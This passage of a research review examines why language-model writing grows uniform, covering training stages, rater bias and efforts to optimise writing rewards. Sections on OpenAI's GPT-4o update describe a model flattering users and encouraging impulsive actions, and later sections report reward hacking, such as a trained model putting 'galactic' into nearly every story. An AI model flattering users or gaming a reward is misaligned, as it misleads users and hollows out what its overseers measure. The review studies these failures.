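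The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which might have affected their similarity. Davey and colleagues checked this without embeddings, by breaking each answer into sequences of four characters. For each pair of answers, they divided the number of sequences found in both by the number found in either. This ratio averaged 0.275 for two answers from the same model and 0.133 for answers from two people. Using only the first 500 characters of each answer barely changed these averages.

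The researchers ran these checks only on repeated answers from the same model. Their comparison of different models with different people used only one embedding model and full-length answers. Cutting the texts is also an imperfect correction, since it means comparing the opening of a long machine answer with what is often a complete human one.

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque. The models' greater variety there is probably a sign of poor writing, because the smallest models wrote incoherent text in some languages, and incoherent texts differ greatly from one another. Any study that rewards low similarity also has to check that the texts are readable.

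The human baseline also has weaknesses. With only three answers per prompt, the estimate for any one prompt is rough, although the average over 390 prompts is more reliable. The volunteers wrote as if they were a helpful assistant, which may have made their answers more alike than their normal writing. OpenAssistant also dates from after ChatGPT's release, so some volunteers may have used a model. Either of these last two problems would make the human answers more alike, so the true gap may be larger than 0.093.

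### Writing from before ChatGPT

Texts written before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, are almost certainly free of its influence. Researchers can use them to check whether human writing has become more uniform since then, or to see what happens when a model rewrites them.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) did both in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, using more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study on 24 August 2026, according to Nature Asia (2026). The researchers scored the complexity of each text's writing and measured the variance of the scores. Lower variance means the texts are more alike in complexity, though they could still differ in other ways.

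Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. The main results cover two prompts, one asking for a rephrasing and the other for corrections to syntax and grammar. The most quoted result, a 21 to 50% fall in variance, comes from this rewriting experiment and doesn't estimate how much human writing has changed.

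Three models, two prompts and two kinds of text gave 12 comparisons. Variance fell significantly in ten, by between 18% and about 50%, so the lower figure of 21% in the paper's abstract is slightly too high. It fell by 16% in another, which could be chance. In the last, when Llama 3 corrected the scientific abstracts, variance rose by 23%. That rise isn't significant by the researchers' main test, but it is by the confidence interval they report beside it. Polishing therefore usually makes complexity more uniform, though these three models are now old.

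Reddit stories, local news articles and scientific abstracts published since 2018 all varied less in complexity after ChatGPT's release. The variance among abstracts had already been falling since at least 2018, but the monthly decline nearly tripled after the release. Without the earlier data, a researcher might have attributed the whole decline to ChatGPT.

For the news articles, most of the drop in variance came immediately after ChatGPT's release, before many contributors could have started using it, which suggests that something else changed at the publisher. The share of apparently machine-written articles also didn't predict later changes in variance, whereas the equivalent share did for the stories and abstracts. Even the result for the stories is fragile, because the statistical test used a 20-month lookback on a series of only 83 months. The study's detector, Binoculars, is also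 better at finding text that a model wrote in full than text that a person wrote and a model polished.

Rewriting also made authors harder to tell apart. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict traits such as age, gender and personality from people's original texts, then tested them on the rewritten versions. The accuracy score fell by about six points out of 100 on average. For age, it fell from 35 to 26, close to the 24 expected from guessing. Some decline is likely after any change of style, because the programs had learned only from the originals. But the errors also leaned in a consistent direction, with the programs more often predicting an older, male or Democratic author for the rewritten texts.

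### When a revision changes the meaning

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* uses an old baseline better, because it pairs each machine revision with a human revision of the same draft. The human revisions date from 2021, when 86 university students drafted essays about self-driving cars, received expert feedback and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Any difference between the human and machine revisions of an essay therefore can't come from the topic, the author of the draft or the feedback.

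The students' revisions moved their essays' embeddings a short way, in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and in much the same direction, into an area that contained none of the human essays. Even a request for minimal edits caused large shifts. Comparing word frequencies gave a similar result. On a scale where 0 means the same words in the same proportions, the students' revisions were mostly 0.2 to 0.3 away from their drafts. Claude Haiku changed the essays least of the models, but its general revisions still averaged 0.48.

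The researchers interpret the shift in embeddings as a change of meaning. Some of it may be a change of style, because embeddings respond to both, and a model that made every essay more formal would shift all their embeddings in one direction. Sourati and colleagues also used embeddings but concluded that rewriting preserved meaning, because 87% of the rewritten texts had a similarity above 0.95 to their originals. They don't report how similar two different texts from the same source would be, so it's hard to judge how strongly 0.95 supports their conclusion.

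An embedding similarity score may not reflect a change in meaning. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar, it wrote that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages, but still concluded that America was not ready. The argument no longer makes sense, yet the two versions could easily have nearly identical embeddings because they share a topic and most of their words.

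The researchers also had 100 people write essays about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Those who had it write much of the essay produced texts that were close together in the embedding space, and took a neutral position 69% more often than people without access. People who used it only for information or advice wrote essays about as varied as those of people without it. This suggests that how people use a model matters more than whether they use one. However, participants chose how much to rely on it, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

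### What an old baseline can't provide

Old texts are cheap and contain no machine writing, but researchers can't go back and give their writers a new task. The 2004 students never wrote a metaphor about time, and asking them for one now wouldn't show what they would have written then. Old baselines therefore work best for tasks that people already did before 2022, such as listing trees, writing Reddit stories or revising an essay.

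Old human texts also can't represent how people write today. Slang, platforms and subjects have changed since 2022, and people who read machine text every day may have begun to imitate it. A difference between a current model's output and an old text therefore includes these changes as well as the effect of the model. The model may also have been trained on the old texts, in which case it could reproduce some of their variety from memory.

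A new human baseline is worth paying for when the question is about people today. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend attention checks and proof of where each answer came from. The simplest way to get that proof is to have people write in a supervised room without access to a model. The evaluator can ask people and models for answers of the same length, draw equal numbers from each, and have readers label the ideas without knowing the source of each answer. Labelling a few hundred answers this way, unlike computing more embeddings, would show whether people choose the river as often as models do.

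## Tracing the common style to a stage of training

Developers build an assistant in stages, and a few publish a copy of the model after each one. Researchers can give every copy the same prompts and see after which stage the answers become alike. First, pretraining produces the base model. Instruction tuning then trains it to reproduce example answers to requests, and preference training follows. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. Two open model families, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, provide copies from the later stages as well as the base models they started from.

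The base model is the hardest to include because it may continue a request for a metaphor with a list of more homework questions. So researchers have to leave it out or reword the prompt, and rewording can change how varied the answers are.

Researchers at first mostly attributed the loss of variety in model outputs to preference training. As Karouzos, Tan and Aletras recount in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback made outputs less varied. O'Mahony and colleagues traced the loss of variety in creative tasks to the reward step. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that variety in stories fell most during direct preference optimization, a form of preference training that learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. West and Potts reported in 2025 that base models did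 better than their further-trained versions at tasks requiring randomness or creativity.

In newer measurements, much of the loss of variety occurs before the model sees any preference data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model at different stages of training by having it continue poems, which a base model can do without instructions. They scored variety as 100% minus the average cosine similarity. The base model scored 45.4%, the instruction-tuned version 20.8% and the preference-trained version 10.8%. Instruction tuning therefore accounts for 24.6 of the 34.6 points lost.

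Karouzos and colleagues made the most complete comparison, using 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Each version answered each prompt 16 times, and the prompts came from 15 tasks. The table shows the change in variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line of models | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
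| Think | -62 | -4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | -38 | -23 | -5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | -7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same stages with different data. Think's example answers came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider mix that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data, and not just the method, determines where variety disappears. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by varying only the number of sources. Instruct also started from Think's instruction-tuned version, which had already lost 62% of its variety, and then regained some.

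Some of the lost variety was bad writing. On story prompts, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6, but GPT-4.1-mini preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, and its stories were no better than the base model's. For tasks with checkable answers, the researchers could separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones. About 83% of the loss remained among correct answers in a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% did in one coding test. The same calculation isn't possible for stories because they have no correct answer.

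One measure of varied word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model's stories to 0.80 in Think's, so a vocabulary score would not have shown that the stories' meanings were converging. The base model's low score may partly reflect the sampling setting, which allowed less randomness than the model's developers recommend.

Instruction tuning doesn't always make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that output can be either less or more varied than the text it is meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct both problems.

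### How much sameness is already in the base model

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that models learn the sameness in pretraining and that later stages reveal or magnify it. They gave Jiang and colleagues' 100 open-ended prompts to two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, took 50 answers per prompt at each stage of training, and averaged the cosine similarity between answers.

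| Model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues call the later increases modest, but Tulu's seems large because the useful part of the scale is so narrow. With the averages from the earlier example (0.85 for pairs with the same idea and 0.70 for pairs with different ones), a rise from 0.706 to 0.802 would mean that the share of pairs with the same idea went from 4% to 68%. Those averages are only illustrative, and changes in formatting may explain part of the rise, but preference training still seems to have had a large effect on Tulu.

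The prompts with the most uniform answers at one stage usually had the most uniform answers at the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. This is weak evidence about the cause, since some prompts leave little room for variety at any stage, such as a request for a sentence ending in "apple".

The table has no column for base models because they need special prompts, which Fortier and colleagues thought would make the comparison unfair. They tested base models separately, on metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B each completed 100 metaphors per topic after three different openings. The plainest opening was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The second listed three well-known metaphors first, and the third began "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant might.

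After the plain opening, the metaphors ranged from rubber bands to worms, though the program that picked out the images worked less well on these messier completions. After the assistant's greeting, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, while OLMo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. So a base model can be very repetitive, though time is an extreme case. On the other four topics, the most common image made up an average of only 34% of the metaphors.

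The example metaphors also made a large difference. After three conventional examples, 99% of the base model's metaphors for time used a river or a thief. After three less familiar examples, about a library, a garden and a kettle, only 29% did, and the rest used 26 other images. The base model had therefore learned both the clichés and many alternatives, and the preceding text affected which it produced. Later training may work partly by making the model write every answer as if it came after the phrase "Happy to help".

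These results don't show that human writing alone produced the sameness. Recent web pages include chatbot output, and a cheerful greeting may prompt a base model to imitate that output. Fortier and colleagues similarly suggest that Qwen3 converged with less prompting because its pretraining data may have contained more assistant-style text.

To test what instruction tuning adds, Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics. The most common image for each of the five topics then had an average share of 39%, although none of the 30 metaphors used it. Adding one metaphor per topic with that image raised the average to 69%. Adding one food metaphor per topic, such as time as a sandwich, didn't make the model use food images. They conclude that the tuning data can amplify convergence but not introduce it.

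Their follow-up shows that this claim is too strong. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the data contained five to seven copies of it. Full-scale instruction sets can contain millions of examples, so a stock image could easily appear that often. The favourite image also differed between the base model with the assistant's greeting and the tuned model for three of the five topics, such as language, where it changed from a bridge to a map. Claude wrote the 30 added metaphors, so an existing assistant's habits may have influenced the result even though the images were different.

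There is good evidence that base models already favour certain clichés and that instruction tuning can strengthen them. It is still unknown how much of the sameness in a finished assistant's writing comes from pretraining, because the base-model tests covered five metaphors and not the 100 prompts.

### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues propose a cause for the losses in preference training. Typicality bias is raters' tendency to prefer familiar, probable wording when quality is otherwise equal. It fits the hedonic fluency model mentioned earlier, and findings that people tend to like things they have met before. Zhang and colleagues write the reward for a text as:

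reward = true quality + a × ln(P)

Here P is the probability that the base model gives the text, and a is the strength of the bias. Preference training adjusts the model to raise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is b times the average of ln(Q/P), where Q is the probability that the trained model gives the text.

At the best balance, reward - b × ln(Q/P) must be the same for every text. If it were higher for one text than another, moving a little probability to the first text would improve the total. Solving for Q gives:

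Q = constant × P × exp(reward/b)

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting in the biased reward adds the factor exp(a × ln(P)/b), which is P raised to the power a/b. The result is:

Q = constant × P^(1 + a/b) × exp(true quality/b)

Suppose three equally good openings for a story have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a is twice b, so the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their total of 0.16 gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of openings falls from 2.8 to 1.9. If the rarest opening were better, it could still become as probable as the most common one, but its advantage in quality would have to be three times as large as without the bias.

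Zhang and colleagues estimated the bias using HelpSteer, a set of rated chatbot answers. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness rating, and tested whether the more probable answer was rated more helpful. Their estimates of a, the strength of the bias, were 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical had 42 to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

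These data show that raters' preferences correlate with typicality, but not that typicality causes them. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness and length, which the regression didn't account for. A clear answer may deserve its higher rating and also be more probable. Helpfulness is also a poor measure of the quality of a story or poem.

The estimates also have to be converted before they go into the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 100-token text, the average is a hundredth of the total, so an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to a = 0.0057. If b = 0.1, using 0.57 unconverted gives a power of 6.7, which would raise the most common opening's share from 0.5 to 0.97. Using 0.0057 gives a power of about 1.06 and a share of 0.51. The paper's evidence therefore supports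 the direction of the effect but doesn't show that it is large.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets, in which the more probable answer won roughly 54 to 62% of the time, but those checks didn't hold correctness constant. GPT-4 made the choices in one of the datasets, so its result can't be evidence of a human bias. Biased preference data also can't explain the larger loss in their Tulu results, which came at instruction tuning.

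### Majorities and averages

Preference training can make a model's outputs less varied even if raters don't favor typical text. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that the penalty for diverging from the starting model causes the trained model to overweight majority opinions. They report more varied outputs after changing how the penalty works.

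The formula for Q shows how training can turn a small majority among raters into a large one in the model's output. Suppose two styles are equally likely in the base model and 60% of raters prefer the first, which again gives a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.405. If b is 0.1, training makes the first style exp(4.05), or about 58 times, as likely as the second, so it appears 98% of the time. The model would match the raters' 60 to 40 proportion only if b were 1.

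Averaging scores over raters also favours safe writing. Suppose three readers each give a safe text 7 out of 10, and give a distinctive one 10, 5 and 5. The safe text has the higher average, 7 against 6.7, although one reader loves the distinctive one. The safe text also wins a pairwise vote, since two of the three readers prefer it.

Now suppose there are three distinctive texts, and each reader loves a different one. A system that could predict each reader's taste could write everyone a text they would rate 10. A system trained on the averages would learn to write the safe text for all three readers, and its evaluators would see a steady 7. This is reasonable if the system has no information about its readers, because a distinctive text chosen at random would score lower on average. But the average doesn't show that every reader could have had a much better text.

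The arithmetic is certain, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the common style it explains. The conditions for it are common, though. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, 25 people compared each pair of answers, and they often disagreed about which was better.

### Overused words and human feedback

A narrower question is whether human feedback leads models to overuse words such as "delve". Juzek and Ward first looked for evidence of this in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), by asking people to choose between scientific abstracts with and without the overused words. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but this result seemed to come mainly from items containing "delve", which some participants may already have associated with ChatGPT. The study therefore couldn't settle the question.

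*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) first compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Each model continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" as a verb rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model's text to 124.9 in the Instruct model's, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The increase for "nuanced" is more than 8,000%, but the base figure represents only about one occurrence, so the percentage means little. The overall pattern is more convincing, because of the 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the abstracts' real second halves.

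This comparison doesn't isolate preference training, because the Instruct model had also gone through instruction tuning. Juzek and Ward argue that instruction tuning isn't known to cause word overuse, but the OLMo and Tulu results make it a more plausible cause. Testing a version of the model from between the two stages would have helped separate their effects.

Juzek and Ward therefore ran an experiment with 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often recruit raters. Participants saw pairs of machine-written abstracts on the same topic and of similar length, one with many of the suspect words and one with few, and chose one from each pair. Nearly half the participants were excluded, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices. In 52.4% of these, participants chose the abstract with more of the suspect words.

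Their main test found that chance was unlikely to explain this preference, but it treated all choices as independent, even though each person made up to 20 and there were only 30 pairs of abstracts. They also ran a regression that allows for this repetition, but they report a test of whether the share differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is 50%. Using the regression's own margin of error, a share at least this far from 50% would occur by chance about one time in eight. The experiment is therefore suggestive at best. It also provides no direct evidence about "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed abstracts containing the best-known AI words.

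Even a preference this small could matter if it is real. With b at 0.1, the calculation used for the 60% majority turns 52.4% into a 72% share. The reason raters would prefer such words is unknown. Juzek and Ward suggest that the raters' age or dialect may contribute, or that people who skim unfamiliar text take certain words as signs of quality.

### Two cases from OpenAI

The evidence is stronger for the origin of a stranger habit, mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Responses using an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. When the company examined its training, it found that in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score answers with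 "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them.

The habit of using creature words also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI attributes this to rewarded answers being reused as examples for instruction tuning, and it found many creature words in GPT-5.5's examples. The link between the reward and the habit is well supported because OpenAI could inspect the reward itself, which outside researchers can't do with a commercial model. Exactly how the habit spread is less certain, because OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that retrains the model with only that reward removed.

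The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 changed the model's tone more seriously. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

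OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. It presents this as an early assessment and doesn't report the effect of each change separately.

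Before the launch, automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users, a decision it later called wrong. A thumbs-up records only whether someone liked one reply, while the testers had read many of the model's answers and knew what the company wanted from it.

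The GPT-4o case makes it plausible that user feedback can push a model's tone in a direction those users later complain about. It doesn't explain the river metaphor, because sycophancy isn't the same as bland prose.

### Why different companies' models converge

The causes described so far could make one model repetitive without making it resemble its competitors. Jiang and colleagues suggest that different companies' models may converge because they share data sources or were trained on text written by other models. But the researchers say the true causes are unclear because companies keep their training details private.

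Shared web data is the simplest explanation for the common style. Fortier and colleagues tested three base models from different organisations. When continuing from the assistant's greeting, all three used a shadow as their most common image for doubt and a bridge for language, so some convergence exists before preference training. But nobody has traced those images to particular web pages, and a preliminary check in the same study found that frequency in the pretraining data doesn't by itself predict which images models converge on.

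Developers are known to train models on other models' outputs. OLMo 3 was trained on answers from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI models. OpenAI says it uses example answers written by people "or existing models", but doesn't say which models. A model trained on another's answers will probably pick up some of its style, and two models trained on answers from the same model will probably resemble each other. It is still conjecture that this explains any particular match, such as the phone-case slogan that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had in common.

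Developers may also use similar reward models and judges. GPT models judged the comparisons behind part of OLMo 3's preference data, and the GPT-4 choices that Zhang and colleagues examined are in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset. Two companies could therefore train their models towards the same judge's preferences without sharing any text. No study described here has measured how much this contributes to the common style.

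Feedback from users could also make models' writing more alike if people who use different assistants reward the same things. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained on such feedback, and Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 to suit voters on a chatbot leaderboard. But these cases show only that feedback affected individual models, not that it made their styles converge.

Researchers could use open models to separate some of these causes. They could train two different base models on the same example answers, then train two copies of one base model on answers from different sources. If the first pair were more alike than the second, the example answers would have more influence on style than the pretraining data. Adding the same preference training to every model would then show how much more alike it makes them. Karouzos and colleagues list direct tests of training data as future work.

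## Improving the writing by optimising a measure

Training a model to score highly on a better measure of writing quality often does less to fix bland prose than developers hope, because a measure that ranks existing texts well can become unreliable once a model learns to raise its score.

Even when a developer only chooses among finished texts, the scores exaggerate the gain in quality. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate with true quality at 0.5, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 20 texts. If scores and quality both follow normal curves, that text's score will typically be about 1.87 standard deviations above average, but its quality will be only about 0.93 above. The rest of the apparent gain is error in that text's favour. Quality still improves because choosing among texts doesn't make the scores less accurate.

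Training can do more damage, because it can fill a model's output with features that were rare when the developer tested the measure. Suppose a word appears in 1% of a model's stories, and the reward model wrongly gives an extra point to any story that contains it. Exactly one story contains the word in only about 2% of pairs, so this mistake can lower the reward model's accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. But the formula for preference training in the previous section, with b at 0.1, multiplies the odds of the word appearing by exp(10), or about 22,000, so more than 99% of the stories contain it after training.

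The developer can recognise this failure when the score keeps rising but new readers see no improvement, or when the model's outputs grow more alike.

### A rising reward and worse stories

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports both signs. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories. Its only reward came from a LitBench reward model, which had learned from Reddit upvotes. At each of 200 steps, the Qwen model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, and the training made the higher-scoring stories in each group more likely. The researchers also tested the Qwen model on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a separate benchmark scored by a language model.

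| Reward used in training | Reward model's score late in training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end, whatever the prompt. The share of the language model's reasoning texts that named the forum r/WritingPrompts also rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored the reasoning.

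The second row of the table shows the researchers' remedy. Every five steps, another language model read 32 of the new stories and could add one penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. A smaller model then checked every story and subtracted half a point for each penalty that applied. The final benchmark score of 60.5 was higher than the best score without penalties, so stopping the original training earlier wouldn't have done as well. The final model trained without penalties had a higher reward but a lower benchmark score, so a developer choosing by reward would have picked the worse model.

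EQ-Bench relies on a language model, so its results show that the scores of two automated judges diverged, which isn't quite the same as readers noticing a decline. But nearly every story is galactic, and that problem is obvious without a judge.

Correcting the reward model didn't solve the problem either. In a parallel experiment on counselling replies, Baldo and colleagues collected the habits that the policy (the model in training) had exploited, and added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's training data so that it would score those habits lower. The policy exploited the new reward model too, mostly through different habits. The two reward models had nearly identical accuracy on the test set, 78.5% and 78.6%, and neither figure indicated that the policy would exploit them.

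### Changing the prompt

Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort and leaves the model unchanged, but an evaluator can still mistake a better score for better writing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about [topic]" on 15 models and 12 topics. One asked for a "creative" metaphor, and another told the model to work out what most models would write and do something else. The strongest rewording began "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery".

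The participation ratio estimates how many independent directions the embeddings vary in. With the poet prompt, the ratio for the models' pooled answers rose from 13.8 to 44.8, so by this measure diversity more than tripled. Length can't explain the increase, because the poet prompt produced the shortest answers.

The ideas changed much less. When a language model labelled the main idea in each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be chance. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeller could classify, but the share it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The unclassified answers may contain new ideas that the count missed, or they may be too obscure to have a clear idea. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't establish whether the rewordings made the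 metaphors better.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the sameness in models' writing to typicality bias and propose a more elaborate prompt, called verbalized sampling. It asks the model for five responses with a probability for each. It has the model sample them at random, either from everything it might write or only from responses with a probability below 0.10. The researchers reason that a model asked for one story gives a stock story, but that its most typical answer to a request for a range of stories is a varied set.

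One of the paper's examples asks for a story that starts with "Without a goodbye". With an ordinary prompt, three stories in a row were about a woman called Elara who vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the three stories were about an email from a departing friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. On the preference-trained Tulu 3 model, it kept about 67% of the base model's variety, compared with 24% for ordinary prompting. The model could therefore still produce much of the variety that ordinary prompting didn't bring out after preference training.

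The evidence about quality is weaker because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored the texts, was also one of the models that wrote them. The basic version of the method lowered the quality scores, though less in larger models. Versions that added step-by-step reasoning or several turns of conversation raised the scores in the larger models.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the method improved human evaluation scores by 25.7%, but the raters judged how different two texts were, not how good they were. The figure roughly matches the increase for poems, from 1.90 to 2.39 on a scale of 1 to 4.

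Asking for several answers may alone provide some of the benefit. Human raters scored the diversity of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain request for five jokes and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. The plain list helped much less for poems and stories, so the probabilities that verbalized sampling requests may matter more there. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about the same as, or worse than, a plain request for all possible answers. However, its published comparison includes simple questions with many correct answers, which are a poor guide to fiction. With either prompt, someone still has to choose which of the five stories to use.

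### Choosing among 20 drafts

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether the reward model they had trained on expert edits could choose the best edited version of a draft. They started with 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Versions of the same two models, fine-tuned on records of expert edits, found weak phrases in each draft and rewrote them, producing 20 edited versions per draft. The researchers discarded any version that the reward model scored lower than the original draft and selected the one with the highest score.

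Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, a randomly chosen edited version and the selected version, with three writers judging each set. The selected version had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the first draft. This means the selected version won about 71% of its comparisons with the other two. The random edit was chosen only from versions that had outscored the draft, so one picked from all the edited versions might have done worse.

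Individual writers agreed with the reward model 80% of the time when the gap in scores was large and 55% of the time when it was small, so it makes sense to replace a draft only when the new version scores clearly higher.

The researchers recruited the nine writers through the mailing lists of leading American MFA programmes, and MFA students had also made the edits used to train the reward model. The writers provided a separate check on the reward model, but they probably applied much the same standard. The comparison included no human writing, and the researchers acknowledge that the improved texts were far below expert quality.

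Choosing from a small set of drafts limits how far a faulty reward can distort the output. A word that appears in 1% of drafts will appear in at least one of 20 drafts about 18% of the time. Even if the reward model picked a draft with that word whenever there was one, only about 18% of the selected texts would contain it. With 500 drafts, the figure would be above 99%, similar to the figure after training.

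### Training on a writing reward

Most reinforcement learning for writing gets its reward from a language model or a reward model, and automated judges then score the results. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen-Plus to compare each new answer with a reference answer to the same request. The new answer earned 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and after each win the next comparison used a stronger reference.

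The researchers always put the new answer second, because language models tend to favour the first text they read. They intended this handicap to push the model to write better. It works only if the judge, Qwen-Plus, has that bias, and some judges favour the second text.

A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 82.2 to 84.5 on the average of three benchmarks, and from 70.2 to 73.2 on EQ-Bench's creative writing test. Language models score all three benchmarks and also supplied the reward, so the benchmark scores may have shared the reward's biases. Lei and colleagues also report an agreement of 0.75 between their reward judge and people, but the counselling experiment showed that good agreement on a test set doesn't guarantee that a reward will stay reliable when a model is trained on it.

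Scores on these benchmarks also vary between papers. On WritingBench, one of the three benchmarks, Lei and colleagues report 87.2, but *R2-Write* (2026), which also rewards a model based on comparisons with a reference, gives 78.2 for what appears to be the same 7-billion-parameter model. A different judge or different settings might explain the 9-point gap, but it is more than twice the 3.5 points that the reinforcement learning added.

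Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, used a narrower reward. They took writing requests with several requirements, such as a style, a format and a length, and collected answers to the full requests and to versions with some requirements removed. They then trained a reward model to score the answers to the full requests higher. Training on this reward raised another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on WritingBench from 57.0 to 64.4, and its score in the benchmark's literature and art category from 53.0 to 59.0.

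WritingBench also scores how well answers meet requirements for style, format and length, so it resembled the reward in what it measured as well as in its use of an automated judge. The results are good evidence that the model learned to follow instructions more closely, but weaker evidence that its craft improved, because a story can meet every requirement in a request and still be dull.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, instead derive the reward from rubrics that they align with human experts. This may bring the reward closer to expert taste. Baldo and colleagues still prefer reward models, partly because a rubric can reward only what its writers thought to include.

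None of these rewards directly discourages a model from writing the same good story every time. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes Darling, a method that rewards answers for differing in meaning as well as for quality. On five benchmarks for creative writing and following instructions, it produced better and more novel answers than training on quality alone. The greater novelty mainly shows that the training worked, since Darling rewards answers for being different. The gain in quality is more interesting, provided that the judge of quality wasn't also part of the reward.

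*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two other methods that build variety into training. One keeps rare but high-quality answers when selecting examples, and the other adds novelty and surprise to the reward. A reward for novelty needs particular care, since the professional writers in Saakyan and colleagues' study didn't judge most of the highly novel expressions creative.

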